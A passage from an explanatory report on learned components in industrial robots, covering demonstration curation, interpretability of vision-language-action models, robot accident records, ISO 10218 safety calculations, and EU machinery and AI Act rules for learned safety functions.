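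In another task, the arm had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training data, the background was usually white when the arm pulled horizontally. The policy learned to rely on the background, so when it was white, the arm often pulled horizontally even with a second book on top, and the second book fell. After curation, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%), up from 11 (44%). This improvement is large enough to be convincing despite the few attempts, although the true success rate after curation could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

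Selecting demonstrations for their apparent quality would have worked less well. Methods that favour consistent motion tended to keep the sliding demonstrations, because picking up the bin involved more varied movements. An engineer watching the demonstrations might also have missed the problem, because every demonstration in these data sets completed its task.

Curation can also do harm. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while in another about 15% of the data was enough. The scores become unreliable when there are few rollouts, and calculating them for a whole data set takes about as much computing as training the policy, which would be a serious burden for a model trained on 100,000 hours of recordings. Calculating the scores with a small policy may reduce this burden. In two of the laboratory tasks, data chosen this way also improved the much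 larger π0. CUPID's scores still don't show what is wrong with a harmful demonstration, so an engineer has to look at the lowest-ranked recordings and work out what they have in common.

### Looking inside a VLA model

Other researchers try to find a fault in the model's internal activations, which some failure detectors also monitor. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks dense activations down into a small number of active features that people may be able to interpret (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026). Ideally, one feature would represent "cup" and another "move left". But a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well without explaining them well. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLA models by Grant and colleagues, in which averaging the activations over all parts of the input destroyed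 information needed for the motion, even though the reconstruction looked accurate.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* uses activation patching on π0.5 and GR00T. This means running a model on two inputs, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. For the policy that followed the towel instead of its instruction, an engineer could copy activations from a run with the opposite instruction, one layer at a time. If copying them changed the motion at no layer, the instruction would have little effect anywhere in the model. If it changed the motion at an early layer but not at later ones, the information would be getting lost in between. This would locate the fault, but correcting it would probably still take better training data.

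Steering means changing a model's activations while the robot is working. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) identifies internal directions associated with concepts such as speed and strengthens them to alter the robot's motion without retraining. The method worked in simulation and on a laboratory arm. Engineers could use it to test quickly whether a suspected feature affects behaviour. It is less convincing as a repair, because an engineer who wants a slower arm can set a speed limit in the conventional controller.

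## What do industrial safety rules require of learned components?

A speed limit in a conventional controller applies regardless of what the robot's policy has learned. Most rules that protect people around robots work the same way. They were developed in response to accidents with robots that had no learned components, and such robots probably still account for most recorded accidents.

### How robots injure people

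Robots rarely kill people at work. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The specific task was recorded in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

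Injuries follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines 369 accidents in South Korea. In 52% of them, the machine caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and 36% were collisions. Maintenance accounted for 43%. Another 46% happened during operation, typically when someone removed debris or checked a product without stopping the robot properly.

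The largest set of records covers mostly milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Contact with an object or machine caused 58% of the claims, and overexertion, such as lifting heavy robot parts, caused about a fifth. In 19% of all claims the robot had no power, so its control software can't have moved it.

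The number of claims fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they had no reliable count of workers, so they couldn't calculate an injury rate. Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous jobs. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* describes a 2025 European analysis in which more robots led to fewer workplace injuries and deaths in those economies.

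### Why accident records rarely identify the software

Robot accidents are hard to find in injury statistics. Layne had to search accident descriptions for words such as "robot" because the official codes had no separate category for robots. The Ohio descriptions are one to three sentences long. In 55% of the claims, reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot stood in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it had power. Reports that omit such basic details are unlikely to mention whether a neural network chose the motion.

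Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況* (2026), from Japan, is a typical official record and describes a death in a single sentence. In June 2025, a temporary worker at a factory making vehicle parts or similar products leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker against the jig, and the worker died the following January. The record gives the hour of the accident and the size of the company, but not why the robot moved or what kind of software controlled it.

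When researchers classify the causes of robot accidents, their categories are too broad to show whether a learned component was responsible. One of Lee and colleagues' categories, "maloperation", covers both workers' mistakes and robot malfunctions. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) attributes more than 60% of 303 accidents to unexpected activation, but a stored program, a colleague pressing a button or a learned policy can all start an arm unexpectedly. The same study found that sensor and signal errors became more frequent in later years, which could reflect growing use of cameras and learned perception, or simply of sensors of any kind.

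In the best-known case of a robot supposedly mistaking a person for an object, a robot at a South Korean vegetable-packing plant pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him in November 2023. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reported that the robot had failed to tell him from a box of vegetables. Police rejected this account. According to Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, they described a simple machine without artificial intelligence that moved boxes onto pallets. Its sensors detected boxes, and security video indicated that the man had come close with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. Early evidence suggested human error, but police were still looking for technical defects.

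A learned component could also contribute to an injury without commanding a dangerous movement. Each dropped or jammed part may bring someone into the robot's workspace, and people have died clearing jams. If a grasp network caused ten jams in a shift and the robot struck the worker clearing the tenth, the report would probably record only that someone had entered the robot's cell while it was running.

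### Protection that works whatever the software decides

Safety rules focus on safety functions, the parts of a machine that people rely on for protection and that must meet a set reliability level. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the complete installation (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*).

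The oldest measure is a fence with a gate that cuts the robot's power when it opens. It works whatever policy controls the robot, as long as people use the gate. In 1981 a Japanese maintenance worker, Kenji Urada, climbed over such a fence instead of opening the gate, accidentally activated the robot and died. Layne advises shutting off all power and locking the switch before any non-routine work inside the fence.

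Where people have to come close to a robot, a plant can use a certified laser scanner. It sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam meets. If anything large enough enters a set zone, the scanner makes the robot slow down or stop. The scanner doesn't classify what it detects, so it can't mistake a person for something else. Certification concerns how often the device itself fails. Many robot safety functions have to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Manufacturers achieve this with measures such as duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests.

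The size of the zone follows from how quickly the robot can stop. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to keep at least this distance from a person:

$$S = v_h\,(t_d + t_b) + d + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 m/s, $t_d$ and $t_b$ are the robot's reaction and braking times, and *d* is the robot's stopping distance. *C* allows for a person's arm reaching into the zone before the sensor responds. The robot arm in the earlier stopping example needs 0.5 s and 0.35 m to stop, so with 0.85 m for a person's outstretched arm, *S* is 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.85 = 2.0 m. The formula assumes that the robot is heading straight for the person, so using it doesn't require predicting what a policy will do next.

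Some robots may touch people, but only gently. OSHwiki, a reference site run by the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took in the requirements for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066, the specification with the force limits mentioned earlier. Engineers can convert a force limit *F* into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring of stiffness *k*:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,m}}, \qquad m = \left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{person}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}\right)^{-1}$$

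Suppose an arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kg hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. The combined mass *m* is then 8 kg, and a force limit of 280 N allows a speed of about 0.63 m/s. A safety-rated controller can enforce that speed limit whatever the policy commands.

This calculation assumes a blunt surface. If the gripper holds a knife, the same force can cause a serious wound. A learned component can therefore create a hazard by picking up the wrong tool, even when the arm obeys its speed limit. The risk assessment, in which a company lists the hazards of an installation before using it, has to cover everything the gripper might pick up, including objects it is not supposed to handle.

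### Goods, tooling and the robot itself

Fences block people and scanners detect them, so a robot alone in its cell can crush a carton, bend its gripper or drive a part into a fixture without setting off a scanner.

A fence around a robot cell would protect bystanders from an arm that moves too close to its joint limits, but it would not protect the arm's own joints. In simulated camera-fault tests by Suh and colleagues, GR00T brought a joint close to the end of its range in 81% of rollouts when the wrist image was frozen, compared with 21% when it was black. On the real arm, with a black wrist image, the typical closest approach to a joint limit was 0.007 radians (0.4 degrees) without proprioception and 0.167 radians with it.

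Force limits designed for the human body don't protect a lightweight box, and stopping the arm can also do harm. For example, a scanner that detects a passer-by halts the arm at once, even if the arm is holding a part in molten metal.

Engineers can protect goods and equipment with similar conventional limits, such as a maximum grip force for each product, a lower torque limit or a forbidden zone around a fixture. These limits don't need safety certification unless people also rely on them for safety. But they work only for hazards that engineers have anticipated, and a fixed zone can't protect loose parts whose positions the robot has to estimate.

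### The rules in December 2026

ISO 10218:2025 leaves a lot of freedom in how a robot's movements are planned. A learned grasp planner is acceptable if the fences, scanners and limits around it keep people safe. But a learned component that is itself the protection, such as a network that detects people and stops the arm, would have to reach the required reliability level. The usual methods for proving this start from faults that engineers can list, such as a broken wire or a stuck relay, whereas a network can fail to detect a kneeling person without any part being broken.

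*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements.

A successor, TS 22440, is meant to change that. ISO/IEC lists its first part as "Requirements". *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the second part as guidance, and the third consists of examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to an ISO/IEC project record. Drafts at this stage normally need further approval before publication, so companies can't yet treat them as settled rules.

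In the EU, the Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This wording clearly covers a system that keeps learning after delivery, but it's less clear whether it covers a network whose weights stay fixed. Such a network can also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

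According to the law firm Cooley, the EU AI Act could have imposed a second, overlapping set of duties on AI safety components in machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moves machinery to a part of the AI Act under which few of the act's provisions apply directly. EUROGIP, a French workplace insurance and prevention body, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

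SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the European Commission must still carry the relevant requirements over into machinery law so that they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* adds that the level of health and safety must stay equivalent. Until the requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation's own provisions will be the main EU rules for learned safety functions in robots. The AI Act's other high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that remain fully under the act.

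The table compares the main requirements for learned safety functions. The AI Act row lists the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which will apply to machine makers only to the extent that the Commission carries them over.

| Document | Testing and other evidence | Explanation or transparency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Safety functions must reach a set reliability level | Instructions for use, but no reasons for single decisions | Emergency stop |
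| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes methods, requires none | Treats explainability as one factor in the risk | Treats the degree of human control as another |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions | Records of safety-related decisions, and planned actions that operators can understand | Correction must be possible at all times |
| EU AI Act | Suitable accuracy and robustness, tested before sale | Output that users can interpret, and automatic logs | People must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it |

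None of these rules requires a heat map or a list of Shapley values. The Machinery Regulation comes closest to a duty to explain, since it requires a machine with some autonomy to communicate to its operators, where relevant, "what it is going to do and why". A display reading "moving to the second bin because the first is empty" could plausibly satisfy this, even if nobody knew which pixels led the network to classify the bin as empty. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but that right applies to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or lending.

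The AI Act's narrower definition of a safety component could also affect robots. According to the European Parliament, functions that only assist users or improve performance don't automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no health or safety risk. The definition might therefore exclude a network that ranks grasps for speed, but it would cover one that decides whether a person is near the gripper.

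### The case for keeping learned components out

Pressure to use learned components for protection is growing as more robots work outside safety fences. *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, finds that the move away from fences is accelerating and presents AI as a way to enable the next generation of safety tools. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) disagrees and favours a fail-safe layer independent of the robot's AI.

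The best argument for separation is that a protective device shouldn't share the weaknesses of the machine it guards. If one camera and one network find both the parts and the people, a frozen image can send the arm in the wrong direction and hide the person in its path. A laser scanner has different weaknesses, and it can be tested thoroughly because its job is simply to stop the robot when any object of a given size is in the zone. Existing devices reach the required reliability, so a plant that can use them has little reason to accept a less certain alternative.

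Conventional sensors can miss people too, though. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe the death of a warehouse worker in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an object in its path. Investigators believe the worker removed a piece of plastic while bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensors' path. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed automatically and the forks came down on him. The sensors may have worked as designed. The worker had not pressed the emergency stop, although the manufacturer required it.

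Software that recognises a person in any posture might prevent such a death. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which examined 77 severe accidents in the United States, calls for guards and for collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities. Its stationary-robot cases included many finger amputations. A scanner at ankle height can't detect a hand, and a 2 m zone around the robot doesn't help a worker who has to load parts by hand. If a coarse sensor stops the robot too often, people may also be tempted to bypass it. Lee and colleagues list access to dangerous places or parts as the direct cause of 148 of their 369 accidents.

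One compromise is to let a learned detector add precautions but never remove them. It could slow the arm when it detects a hand, while the scanner could still stop the arm regardless of the detector's output. If the detector misses the hand, the scanner still protects the worker. The main drawbacks are unnecessary slowdowns and the risk that workers come to trust the detector and stand closer to the arm. This arrangement wouldn't let a company shrink the scanner's zone or remove a fence, so it is less useful to a company that wants people and robots to work side by side.

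### The case for statistical evidence

Safety standards already accept a small risk of failure. A scanner rated at performance level d can still fail, but only very rarely. Supporters of statistical evidence can argue that standards should accept the same risk from learned detectors. It makes no difference to a worker whether the robot failed to stop because of a faulty relay or a faulty network. If the network fails less often than the relay, excluding the network makes the worker less safe.

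It is difficult to show that a learned component meets such a limit. By the test-size rule given earlier, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours requires about three million hours of testing without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock would need 125 days. Only hours with someone near the robot test whether it would detect a person, so the real trial would take much longer. Retraining produces a different model, so strictly speaking the count then starts again.

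A scanner's reliability figure is easier to support because it comes from the failure rates of known parts, and a given type of relay ages in much the same way in any factory with similar conditions. A learned detector's error rate can change when workers get new overalls or the factory changes its lighting. A company would therefore have to define the conditions in which its evidence holds, then monitor whether the plant stays within them. This monitoring is as hard as recognising any other out-of-distribution input.

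Redundant detectors could reduce the amount of testing. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million cases. But if they learned from similar images, the second might miss 10% of the people the first misses. Both would then miss one person in 10,000, 100 times as many as if their misses were independent. Pairing a camera-based detector with a radar or laser sensor should help, because harsh light or an unusual posture is less likely to cause both to miss someone. Engineers would still have to measure how often the two fail together.

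Statistical evidence therefore suits learned components best where conditions are narrow, the system gets many relevant trials and an independent sensor can catch what it misses. A system that detects hands at one loading station fits this description better than one that detects people anywhere in a factory.

### The case for requiring explanations

Test results are weak evidence about conditions that nobody tested. A detector might find every worker in a trial because all of them wore orange vests, then miss a visitor in a dark coat. An explanation could reveal the reliance on vests before the visitor arrives, just as a heat map suggested that one detector detected people by their heads. The strongest reason to demand explanations is that they could expose a failure that statistics from the same factory would miss. Opacity is one of the concerns behind the Machinery Regulation's independent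 assessments of self-learning safety functions.

Critics can reply that an explanation is evidence only if it accurately reflects how the model works, and the methods described earlier often disagree. A plausible but wrong heat map could lead an assessor to approve a dangerous detector. Allowing only models simple enough to read would avoid this problem, but it could exclude a more accurate network and lead to more injuries. As with picking, nobody could review an explanation of each decision in time.

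A more practical requirement would be to use explanations before approval to find misleading cues, such as the vests, and then to test each cue. Because the evidence for approval would come from the tests, an unreliable map would lead to some wasted tests but wouldn't by itself justify approval.

After an accident, recorded data would probably be more useful than a ready-made explanation. With the camera images, the robot's commands and the exact software version, investigators could rerun the model, changing one part of the image at a time to see when the robot would have stopped. The Machinery Regulation requires some autonomous machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year and a log of safety software versions for five years. But these duties concern safety functions, so if a company keeps its learned policy outside those functions, as the first position recommends, the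 law may not require any record from the policy that produced the fatal movement.
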